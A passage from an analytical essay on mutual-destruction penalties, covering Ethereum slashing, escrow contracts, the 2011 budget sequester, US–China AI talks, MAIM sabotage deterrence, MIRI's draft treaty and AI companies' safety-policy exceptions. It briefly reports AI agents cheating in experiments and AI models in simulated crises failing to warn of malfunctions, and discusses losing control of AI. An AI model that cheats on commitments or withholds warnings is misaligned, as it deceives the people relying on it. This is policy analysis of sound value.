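The correlation penalty is risky because it treats many simultaneous mistakes the same way as a conspiracy. If a software bug made a third of all validators vote twice, those validators would lose their whole deposits even though nobody had planned it. Ethereum's documentation gives this as a reason for operators to use a variety of software.

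Edgington reports that no correlation penalty above zero had been charged under the rules before the 2025 upgrade. Those rules rounded the penalty down to a whole ETH, so for a deposit of 32 ETH it stayed at zero until about 1% of all deposits had been slashed within the same 36 days. The accident record therefore covers only the system's milder penalties and provides little evidence of how the correlation penalty would work in practice.

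Ethereum's trigger is also unusually good. Two contradictory signatures prove an offence, and 81% of the first 248 offences were identified within ten slots, or two minutes. Outside monitors of the same blockchain can be much less reliable. *Don't Trust, Verify*, a study of a leading website that displays Ethereum data, found that the site wrongly showed more than 75% of slashable offences as unpunished. Each of these errors could have triggered a penalty tied to the site's data instead of the signatures. Equipment that infers a forbidden training run from power use would provide evidence more like the site's data than the signatures.

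The low stakes make it hard to apply these rates to a treaty. An operator that loses 0.06 ETH per validator can fix its setup, deposit more money and carry on. People would surely take more care if a slip could shut down a country's data centers, but slashing records can't show how much more. They do show that professional companies with money at stake still make a well-known mistake years after others first made it.

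### Coalitions that block the penalty

Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) point out in *Too Late to Slash* that slashing takes effect only when validators include the penalty in a block, so a large enough group of cheats can avoid punishment by leaving it out. A count of accidents would not reveal this weakness.

The usual argument for slashing is that an attacker has to offend before it can find out whether others will join. Chung and Liu-Zhang describe a way to find out first:

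1. Validators register their willingness to attack in a smart contract. They have not yet signed any conflicting blocks, so there is nothing to punish.
2. At a deadline, the contract checks whether the group is large enough to control which transactions enter the ledger.
3. If it is too small, everyone goes back to following the rules.
4. If it is large enough, members sign the conflicting blocks, keep the evidence out of the ledger and withdraw their deposits.

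Joining costs nothing if the plan fails and pays if it succeeds, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium for any positive gain, however small compared with the deposits. A member might still report the others to collect the reward. To prevent this, each member posts a second deposit, which all members forfeit if anyone in the group is slashed.

The model is idealized because it ignores the likely fall in the price of ether after a successful attack, which would hurt the attackers. Chung and Liu-Zhang also accept that people outside the protocol could still punish the attackers through a court or by agreeing to restart the ledger. An automatic penalty is therefore only as independent as whoever runs the system that imposes it. Doomsday equilibria protect against coalitions in theory, but not if the coalition can switch off the punishment.

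A penalty can also give criminals something to threaten people with. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) considers a criminal who can use a stolen key to get a victim's validators slashed and demands a ransom. The victim can't leave quickly, because withdrawing takes at least 27 hours, and weeks or months if many others are leaving too. The criminal can threaten to slash the validators as soon as the victim tries. A stolen key is worth more when the penalty is larger, so cutting the initial penalty from 1 ETH to 0.0078 ETH made this threat much weaker for anyone with a few validators.

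### Double-deposit escrow

Double-deposit escrow is a smaller version of a mutual-destruction penalty for trades between strangers. Buyer and seller both lock money in a smart contract, and both lose it unless both confirm that the trade went well. The documentation for Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum contracts, includes a nearly identical sample contract in which only the buyer confirms delivery.

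Suppose a camera costs 100 and is worth 120 to the buyer and 80 to the seller. Each locks up 200, and the buyer's 200 includes the price. Once both confirm, the contract returns 100 to the buyer and pays 300 to the seller.

| What happens | Buyer's net result | Seller's net result |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ships, both confirm | 20 | 20 |
| Seller ships, buyer never confirms | −80 | −280 |
| Seller doesn't ship, buyer refuses to confirm | −200 | −200 |
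| Seller doesn't ship, buyer confirms anyway | −100 | 100 |

A buyer who has the camera gains 100 by confirming. If the seller expects the buyer to refuse confirmation when no camera arrives, the seller gains 20 by shipping and loses 200 by not shipping. Neither has a reason to cheat, and they don't need a judge to enforce the deal.

As the last two rows show, a buyer who received nothing loses 100 by confirming anyway and 200 by refusing. A dishonest seller can exploit this by keeping the camera and telling the buyer to confirm to save half of their deposit. The buyer's threat to refuse is not subgame perfect, and neither was the victim's threat to destroy both states.

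A smaller deposit makes a cheated buyer more likely to refuse to confirm. If the buyer locks 105, refusing costs only 5 more than giving in, and many people would pay 5 to make a cheat lose 200. But a smaller deposit also makes an honest seller easier to extort. After the camera arrives, the buyer can demand a bribe for confirming, since holding out would cost the buyer 5 and the seller 300.

Honest trades can also fail because the buyer loses a key, falls ill or forgets to reply. If this happens after 1% of deliveries, the seller's expected gain falls from 20 to 17. If it happens after about one delivery in 15, the seller would do better not to trade. A deadline would release the money, but it would also let one party cheat by waiting. If the contract pays the seller after 30 days, the seller can ship nothing, and if it refunds the buyer, the buyer can keep the camera without confirming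 delivery.

### Deposits for AI agents

The same contracts would work for AI agents, which can sign transactions as easily as people can. Sun and colleagues argue that blockchains are already a testing ground, because trading programs there make binding commitments with millions or billions of dollars at stake. Those programs mostly follow strategies that people wrote, so they provide limited evidence about agents that choose their own strategies.

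Sun and colleagues describe two ways to make sure an agent keeps a commitment. One is a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the program it promised to run. In 2023, this slowed models as small as GPT-2 by a factor of 10 to 20. The other is to monitor the agent and penalize it for cheating, as slashing does. Most existing systems used monitoring because it had less overhead, but Sun and colleagues warn that it falls short when a rare opportunity to cheat is worth far more than the deposit. The relay attack was probably such a case.

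A contract can reliably destroy a deposit when a sensor or another agent reports cheating, but it can't verify that the report is true. It also can't easily verify that ten agents have ten different owners, so one owner could hold several places in a group and risk only some of its money.

Blockchain slashing is in daily use, but shared deposits for AI agents are mostly still proposals. Sun and colleagues called for research rather than describing a product. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 to help AI agents on Ethereum find and trust one another, lets outside validators check an agent's work but leaves any deposits and slashing to separate protocols. A penalty that takes every agent's deposit when one cheats would be easy to program, but there seems to be no public record of one operating at scale. Its accident rate is therefore unknown, and the experiments in which cheating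 spread among agents suggest it could be high.

### The budget sequester of 2011 to 2013

Governments have tried a mutual penalty too. In 2011 Republicans in the US Congress refused to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing without spending cuts. The Budget Control Act, which President Barack Obama signed that August, raised the limit and gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until late November to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not pass a plan by mid-January 2012, automatic cuts called the sequester would begin a year later.

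The cuts were meant to be unacceptable to both parties. They totaled about $109 billion a year. Half came from defense, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and half from other programs, many of which Democrats wanted to protect. The law spared Social Security and Medicaid and limited the cuts to Medicare.

Despite the threat, the committee gave up in November 2011 without a plan, largely because the parties could not agree on taxes. At the start of 2013, Congress postponed the cuts by two months. They took effect on March 1 and totaled about $85 billion for that year.

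The trigger was nearly perfect, since anyone could see whether Congress had passed a plan by the deadline. The problem was that each party could hope the other would concede. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party loses 6 if it concedes, 10 if the cuts happen, and nothing if it holds out and the other side concedes. It then does better by holding out whenever it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to concede. If both put the chance at 50%, both hold out and lose 10, when each would have lost only 6 by conceding. If the loss from the cuts were 100, a party would hold out only if it were more than 94% sure the other would concede. A harsher penalty might therefore have forced a deal, but the damage would have been far worse if it had failed.

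The delay also weakened the threat. The first cuts came more than a year after the committee failed, with an election in between, so both parties could expect to renegotiate. Some Republicans preferred the cuts to higher taxes, so the penalty wasn't their worst outcome. The cuts were painful but bearable, at roughly 3% of federal spending.

Congress softened the penalty once it began to disrupt services. In April 2013, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights across the country, and within a week Congress passed a law that let the aviation agency move money to end the leave. That December the parties agreed to restore about $63 billion over the next two years, and later deals restored more. Lawmakers could do this because the penalty was a set of spending limits that a new law could change, whereas a penalty that destroyed data centers could not be reversed by passing a law.

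## Penalties in AI treaty and deterrence proposals

The budget sequester was backed by law, but as of early December 2026, the United States and China appear to have no binding agreement on AI that a penalty could enforce. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI at three meetings this year. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they talked about guardrails in Beijing in May and signed nothing.

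China and the United States got a little further at their September summit in Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents as the seventh outcome. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) adds that the two militaries planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit still ended without a formal AI agreement.

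Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover AI testing methods as well as the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of that week, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in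 mid-December.

Even with no penalty attached, an alert channel could prevent a false trigger by letting a state report that its equipment has malfunctioned before its rival reacts. The AI models in Payne's simulated crises never gave such a warning. The Shenzhen understanding would seem to rule out Forethought's version of a mutual-destruction penalty, in which AI systems bomb data centers without human approval. It might not rule out chips that shut themselves down, since a shutdown is not really a military operation.

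### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would break any promise to pause AI development unless someone threatened force, because their armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid. They also don't expect rivals to wait for a treaty. Their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on threats of sabotage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, as the most dangerous bid for dominance. In its illustration, a developer has one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and copies it 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Rivals would want to stop such a project because a state that controlled the result might become powerful enough to overcome their nuclear deterrents,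 and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone.

Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

1. **Espionage** against a developer's staff, devices and offices.
2. **Covert sabotage**, such as stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training or making chips fail more often.
3. **Open cyberattacks** on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. **Physical attacks** on the same targets.
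5. **Broader hostilities**, including attacks on many data centers at once and threats to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that a developer could do little to prevent sabotage. Burying a data center could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

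Under the proposal, governments would prepare for this standoff so that it doesn't turn into a war. States would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance and agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. They would build data centers far from cities and improve their cyberweapons so that they wouldn't need missiles. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs ordinary consumer services. An AI system might carry out the inspections and report only whether the site complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets. The standoff is meant to last years rather than decades, until states find something more stable.

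### Whether MAIM is a mutual-destruction penalty

The deterrence proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues differs in most respects from a mutual-destruction penalty. A state that successfully sabotages a rival keeps its own data centers, no agreement is required, and leaders decide whether to take each step. The highest level of the escalation ladder could ruin both sides, but only through war, and no one sets that outcome in advance. The closest match is "joint off-switches", which the proposal mentions in a single phrase as a form of sabotage that several states could carry out together.

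In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics who judged MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They write that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM acts before its rival finishes building superintelligence. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

Acting early makes the threat easier to believe. If successful sabotage puts both states back to 1, the victim prefers it to accepting 0, so the threat is as believable as Alice's threat to cancel the sale of her house. The difficulty is that the sabotaged state might strike back. If r is the chance that this leads to a war costing each side 100, sabotage is worth

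1(1 − r) − 100r = 1 − 101r

This is better than 0 only if r is below about 1%. But a government that expected a rival with superintelligence to dominate it might value that outcome at −50, and would then accept up to a 50% risk of war. MAIM's credibility therefore depends less on the sabotage than on how bad each government thinks losing the race would be.

The lower of those two figures, a 1% risk of nuclear war, is more than 3,000 times the risk of losing control of AI that Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to accept. They set that limit at about three in a million, the same limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

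Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who sabotaged its project. A government that expects to lose a training run has less reason to start one, whoever the saboteur is, and an anonymous saboteur has less reason to fear retaliation. However, this is in tension with another of their arguments, that early acts of sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government can't take warning from an attack it doesn't notice, and it may mistake an ordinary breakdown for a warning. The original paper observes that training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, which gives saboteurs good cover but also means that a failed cooling system might look like the first step in an escalation.

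### Whether a rival could see the danger coming

Acting early also makes the trigger less reliable, because the state must judge what a project will become instead of checking what it has done. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold expects both false alarms and missed threats. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead, and activate their sabotage plans. Or they might miss a new type of model that gave China a decisive lead.

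Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors:

- Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but progress may come from better algorithms or more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond.
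- Many laboratories do this work, some of them at several sites.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, because the agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A state that wants to avoid sabotage also has a reason to spread false information about how far behind it is.

These problems affect both the detection rate (d) and the false-alarm rate (e). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5% chance of preparing a bid for dominance in any year. Intelligence agencies report 80% of real bids, and wrongly report a bid in 10% of the years without one. A report would then be correct only about 30% of the time.

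A frightened government might act on it anyway. If the government thinks missing a real bid would be ten times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project, it should act whenever a bid is more than about 9% likely. The panel in the earlier example, deciding whether to ruin two states, wanted to be 91% sure. MAIM reverses that caution because the people judging the evidence fear the suspect and expect to survive the penalty. Arnold describes how this could lead each side to consider attacking first, because each thinks the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough.

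One country may be harder to watch than the other. Arnold thinks China has had the easier job of monitoring, because security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese firms work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance, although many of those firms do publish their models. Poor detection calls for a much larger penalty, so a shared penalty harsh enough to deter the country that is harder to watch would be far harsher than the other country needs.

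Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that the inspections and agreed escalation ladder they propose would reduce it. This is a fair reply if the alternative is an unregulated race in which states would sabotage one another anyway, but it helps much less with designing an automatic penalty. Arnold mentions in passing that sabotage plans might already be set to activate automatically. At the invented rates above, most of those activations would be mistakes.

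### Red lines and the will to act

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare AI development with nuclear deterrence, which they think seven features made stable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it and trace it to an attacker. The victim's own missiles would probably survive the attack and reach their targets. Launching by accident is hard, and both sides understand all this. AI development has no equivalent of the launch. If a state advances by small steps, its rival has to decide which step is too much, as with the salami tactics described in Slantchev's lectures.

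Nuclear warnings have been less clear than this comparison suggests, as the record of false alarms shows. Officers still had the advantage that a real attack would soon produce explosions. A government that waits for similar proof of superintelligence may act too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors, is a usable red line because it would clearly justify disruption. The line has to leave enough time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. They also deny that a red line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how much damage it would take, and no rival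 seems willing to test the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably."

Ambiguity may help MAIM deter when people make the decision, because officials can interpret a vague threshold, talk to the other side and change their minds. An automatic penalty needs an exact threshold, so ambiguity is of no use to it.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would carry out their threats. Training an AI model is currently normal, but firing missiles at a data center is not. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. In the calculation above, these leaders would estimate a high risk of war (r) and consider losing the race bearable.

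The United States could try to push them towards that view. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it commits in advance to massive retaliation against sabotage, protects its data centers and hides its progress. They admit this would be risky. If China had already committed to sabotaging any American bid for dominance, each country would be committed to a step that required the other to back down, which is what makes commitment races dangerous. Hidden, fortified data centers would also make it harder for China to tell a harmless project from a bid for dominance.

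The threat of a milder response may be easier to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing a model among the covert forms of sabotage. Theft narrows a rival's lead without destroying anything, so in the game it reduces the lone cheat's gain of 5 rather than adding a loss. A mistaken theft would do far less harm than a mistaken missile strike. But theft would leave two governments with a dangerous model instead of one, so it is a poor response to a project that someone might lose control of.

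### The case for earlier red lines

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists conditions for deterrence to work. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line. Its rival must be able to communicate that line, see when the state crosses it, and seem able and willing to respond. The state must also stand to lose more from the response than it would gain from the forbidden act, and it must care about such losses.

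Dangerous AI abilities are hard to define and detect, which is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any sufficiently good programming model may also be good at AI research, so a threshold based on dangerous abilities would also cover a lot of ordinary development. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. Foreign intelligence services would have to make the same judgments with less access to the model.

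Hendrycks and colleagues say that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But MIRI points out that a state can hardly threaten to punish a breach that it needs those inspections to detect. The state could instead threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, but this would look like blackmail, and other states would have good reason to resist.

The essay argues that sabotage is unlikely to stop a project for long, because developers can go back to a saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also reports that when players act out an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them. Only a few of these games have been played, and the players had to guess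 what real cyberweapons could do.

If sabotage only causes delay, it may not deter a government that hopes to dominate the world. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes a forbidden act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. Denial tends to be more stable. MIRI expects that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, the most severe steps on its escalation ladder, because denial would be too weak.

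MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, because inspectors can count chips. The essay accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI and so give states more to gain by breaking the rules, but the better trigger could easily outweigh this.

The earlier formula for losses from errors shows how large the improvement could be. Suppose that with a late red line, the temptation to cheat is 2, the detection rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Each complying state then loses 0.25 a round to false alarms. With an early line, the temptation might double to 4, but the detection rate might rise to 90% and the false-alarm rate fall to 1%. The loss would then be less than 0.005 a round.

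Hendrycks and Khoja are close to this position. They write that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. The remaining disagreement is whether threats of sabotage can get states to accept the inspections.

### A penalty no worse than complying

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether sabotage is a severe enough penalty to deter a state from pursuing an AI project. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues conclude that even a credible threat might not deter, because losing the project to sabotage is essentially the same as giving it up. A government might as well try and see whether the saboteurs succeed.

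The numbers from the game show how much extra loss is necessary. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and let k be what the cheating state loses on top of being put back to 1, such as the money it spent. Stopping voluntarily is also worth 1. Trying is worth

5(1 − s) + (1 − k)s

which is no better than 1 only if k is at least 4(1 − s)/s. If sabotage works 90% of the time, losing 0.44 is enough. If it works half the time, k has to be 4. And if k is zero, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

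This version assumes that the state gets nothing for stopping. If an agreement is worth 3 to each side, being put back to 1 is a loss, so an attempt is easier to deter. The objection is therefore stronger against MAIM as a standoff than against sabotage as a way to enforce a treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research. It might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking sabotage. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know its intentions and could respond to them. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences.

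That is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a burden on reckless projects, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter one. The obvious way to make it a deterrent is to increase k, and a mutual-destruction penalty would increase k enormously. The RAND objection can therefore also be read as an argument for a harsher penalty. But Rehman and colleagues were just as worried about attacks launched too early on poor intelligence, and a higher k would make each of those mistakes worse.

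Two of the three have since worked on alternatives to sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to discourage conflict by making states more resilient, without holding back American AI. The name suggests a state that can ride out a rival's breakthrough, as missile submarines can ride out a first strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

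In the game, resilience reduces the payoff for cheating alone. If a state's defenses were good enough to lower that payoff from 5 to 2.5, complying would be the better reply to a complying rival even without a penalty. Resilience also has no trigger, so it can't be set off by mistake. But it is unclear whether any defense would hold against a rival whose AI was far better than people at designing weapons. If none did, the payoff for cheating alone would return to 5.

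### MIRI's draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts MIRI's preference for early red lines into legal form. It accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, and its drafters, who say they aren't policymakers, offer it as an illustration. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. States would have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in sites open to inspection.

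The limit on uninspected chips makes the main training limit fairly hard to break. The largest cluster that a state could legally keep outside the inspected sites is 16 H100s, which perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at their full rated speed. That cluster would need two years to reach the main training limit, and reaching it in a month would take about 390 chips. The limits are weaker for existing models, because the same 16 chips could break the lower limit for further training in 73 days.

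A new international agency would run the treaty, and its Executive Council would decide whether a state had broken it. The Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but each has one vote and there is no veto. The ordinary procedure is slow and involves many people:

1. A state that suspects another notifies it and the Council. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain.
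2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Council can order an inspection by majority vote. The suspect must then let inspectors in within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it may impose closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions."

No step in this procedure is automatic, and the penalties fall on the violator. An innocent state would probably have a chance to clear itself. If each of the 15 members had an independent 10% chance of wrongly believing an accusation, a majority would be mistaken only about once in 30,000 cases. In practice, the members would all read the same inspectors' report, so their error rate would be closer to the report's, and they might also vote with their allies.

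The second procedure is faster. If a member has "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, it may take Protective Actions on its own. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a state should use them only as a last resort, after trying measures such as sanctions. The state must publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop when the threat has ended. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalize a state that acted without good reason.

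This amounts to MAIM with rules. The treaty would give states much better information than spying can, but each state could still attack based on its own reading of the evidence. If five states were able to attack and each had a 1% chance a year of wrongly deciding to, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 5% a year. The attacker could be punished after a review, but the data center would already have been destroyed.

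Members also promise not to treat a properly conducted Protective Action as a provocation or to retaliate against it. This promise would help if both sides agreed that a breach had happened. But a government that had lost a data center over a breach it hadn't committed would surely dispute that the action was proper, and the promise would then do little to restrain it.

Other rules reduce the number of false alarms or make them less harmful. A state that discovers a forbidden training run on its territory has to stop and report it, which gives it a way to admit a mistake. A state planning a smaller run that needs approval may go ahead if the agency hasn't replied or asked for more time within 30 days. A breakdown in communication therefore lets the work continue, whereas under Plan A the chips stop if the other government goes silent. Letting work continue protects the economy but could also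 allow a dangerous run. One definition has the opposite effect, because it counts unauthorized development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors don't have to prove a motive, but a careless laboratory could expose its country to a strike.

The treaty's closest equivalent to a severe, predetermined penalty applies to states that withdraw. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it is still subject to Protective Actions. This would be an enormous loss for a country with a large AI industry, but the other members would keep their own chips, and a year leaves plenty of time to negotiate. It is also unclear who could make the United States or China comply.

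### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Severity | Automaticity | Reliability of the trigger | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Ranges from a spoiled training run to war | None; leaders choose each step | Poor, because leaders must predict what a project will become | High for a spoiled run, low for a bombed data center |
| Draft treaty, Council decision | Monitoring, sanctions or loss of chips, for the violator | None; majority vote | Fairly good for chips and large training runs, poor for research | High, unless the Council has hardware destroyed |
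| Draft treaty, one state acting alone | Up to military strikes on AI hardware | None; the state decides | Depends on one state's evidence | Low for strikes |
| Plan A, chip codes | Both countries lose the use of their chips | Partial; chips stop without a code, but a government decides to withhold it | Good for known chips, none for hidden ones | High |
| Resilience | No penalty | None | No trigger | No penalty to reverse |

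Only Plan A, with its shared loss of chips, comes close to a mutual-destruction penalty, and a government still has to decide to impose it. The other proposals either penalize only the violator or include no penalties. Their designers may have thought it unnecessary to harm a state that had complied. The formula is consistent with that view for breaches that inspectors can easily see, because a mild penalty is then enough.

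The case for harsher penalties is stronger where breaches are easy to hide, but the trigger is also less reliable there. The draft treaty bans certain kinds of research, including work on more efficient training methods, and a few people with laptops could do some of it. Suppose inspectors caught 5% of this research and raised false alarms 3% of the time. To deter it, a penalty shared by both states would have to leave each with a payoff of −92. The expected payoff from complying would then be only 0.15, much less than the 1 each state gets with no agreement.

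The draft agreement relies mostly on gentler measures for research. Inspectors would interview scientists and work inside some organizations, and each country would punish its own offenders in proportion to the offense. But the article on Protective Actions also covers banned research, so a state could bomb a laboratory's data center because of what it believed the scientists there were working on. Restricting the use of force to hidden chips and oversized training runs would remove the cases where a mistake is most likely.

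## Penalties in AI companies' own commitments

Several AI companies have already promised, without a treaty, to hold back dangerous models under certain conditions. Three leading developers make these promises in published safety policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026). Each of the three has also left itself room to do less if its rivals do less.

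| Company | Promise to hold back | What changes if rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If it clearly leads, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise ends when "we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| OpenAI | It will not release a model with High capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk; at Critical capability, this also covers development | "we may adjust our requirements" |
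| Google | It will release a model with critical capabilities only if the remaining risk is at "an acceptable level" | If similar models have few safeguards, the risk added by releasing Google's "is likely low" |

OpenAI attaches four conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would then announce the change publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

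Anthropic also says that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it can. If rivals are close behind and even one of them is careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The companies justify these exceptions with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Google similarly writes that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant organizations adopt them.

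### How one company's breach can end restraint for all

An exception of this kind works like a shared penalty. Suppose three companies each keep up costly safeguards as long as the other two do. If one drops them, the others may follow, and under the earlier payoffs each company's payoff would then fall from 3 to 1, including for the two that kept their word. The threat is credible because a company that cares about its market share will want to relax its safeguards once a rival has.

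A company's mistaken belief that a rival has dropped its safeguards can have the same effect as a breach. Suppose each of the three companies has a 5% chance of making this mistake each year. The chance that at least one does is about 14% a year, or 54% over five years. The mistaken company then relaxes its own safeguards, which gives the other two a real reason to relax theirs. By then, nobody can easily tell that the collapse began with an error. In the nuclear cases, by contrast, officers could wait a few minutes and see that no missiles had arrived.

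OpenAI's conditions would help against this. Confirming the facts first makes false alarms less likely, and a public announcement gives the accused rival a chance to reply. Staying above the rival's level also limits how far safeguards can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 10 on some scale and it believed a rival's were at 4, it could drop to 5, and a rival with the same rule could then go no lower than 6.

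Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is weak in a different way, because it depends on the least careful one. If Anthropic had five relevant rivals and each independently had a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only 59%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

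### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's earlier policy made a firmer promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outpaced the company's safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. The promise is not publicly known to have ever forced Anthropic to pause training, and the company removed it in version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

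Anthropic gave up the promise as it was becoming more likely to constrain the company. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that confidently ruling out one of the old policy's thresholds, for AI that can do AI research, was "becoming increasingly difficult," though it judged that its newest model had not crossed that threshold.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about the loss of firm commitments, but wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." In April, version 3.1 of the policy made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Every company already has that freedom, so it gives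 rivals very little to rely on.

Anthropic can easily rewrite its policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect, whereas a state leaving MIRI's draft treaty would have to give a year's notice. Farrell and Maskin worried that two parties might agree to cancel a punishment after a breach, but Anthropic can cancel its own promise before any breach, without asking anyone who relied on it.

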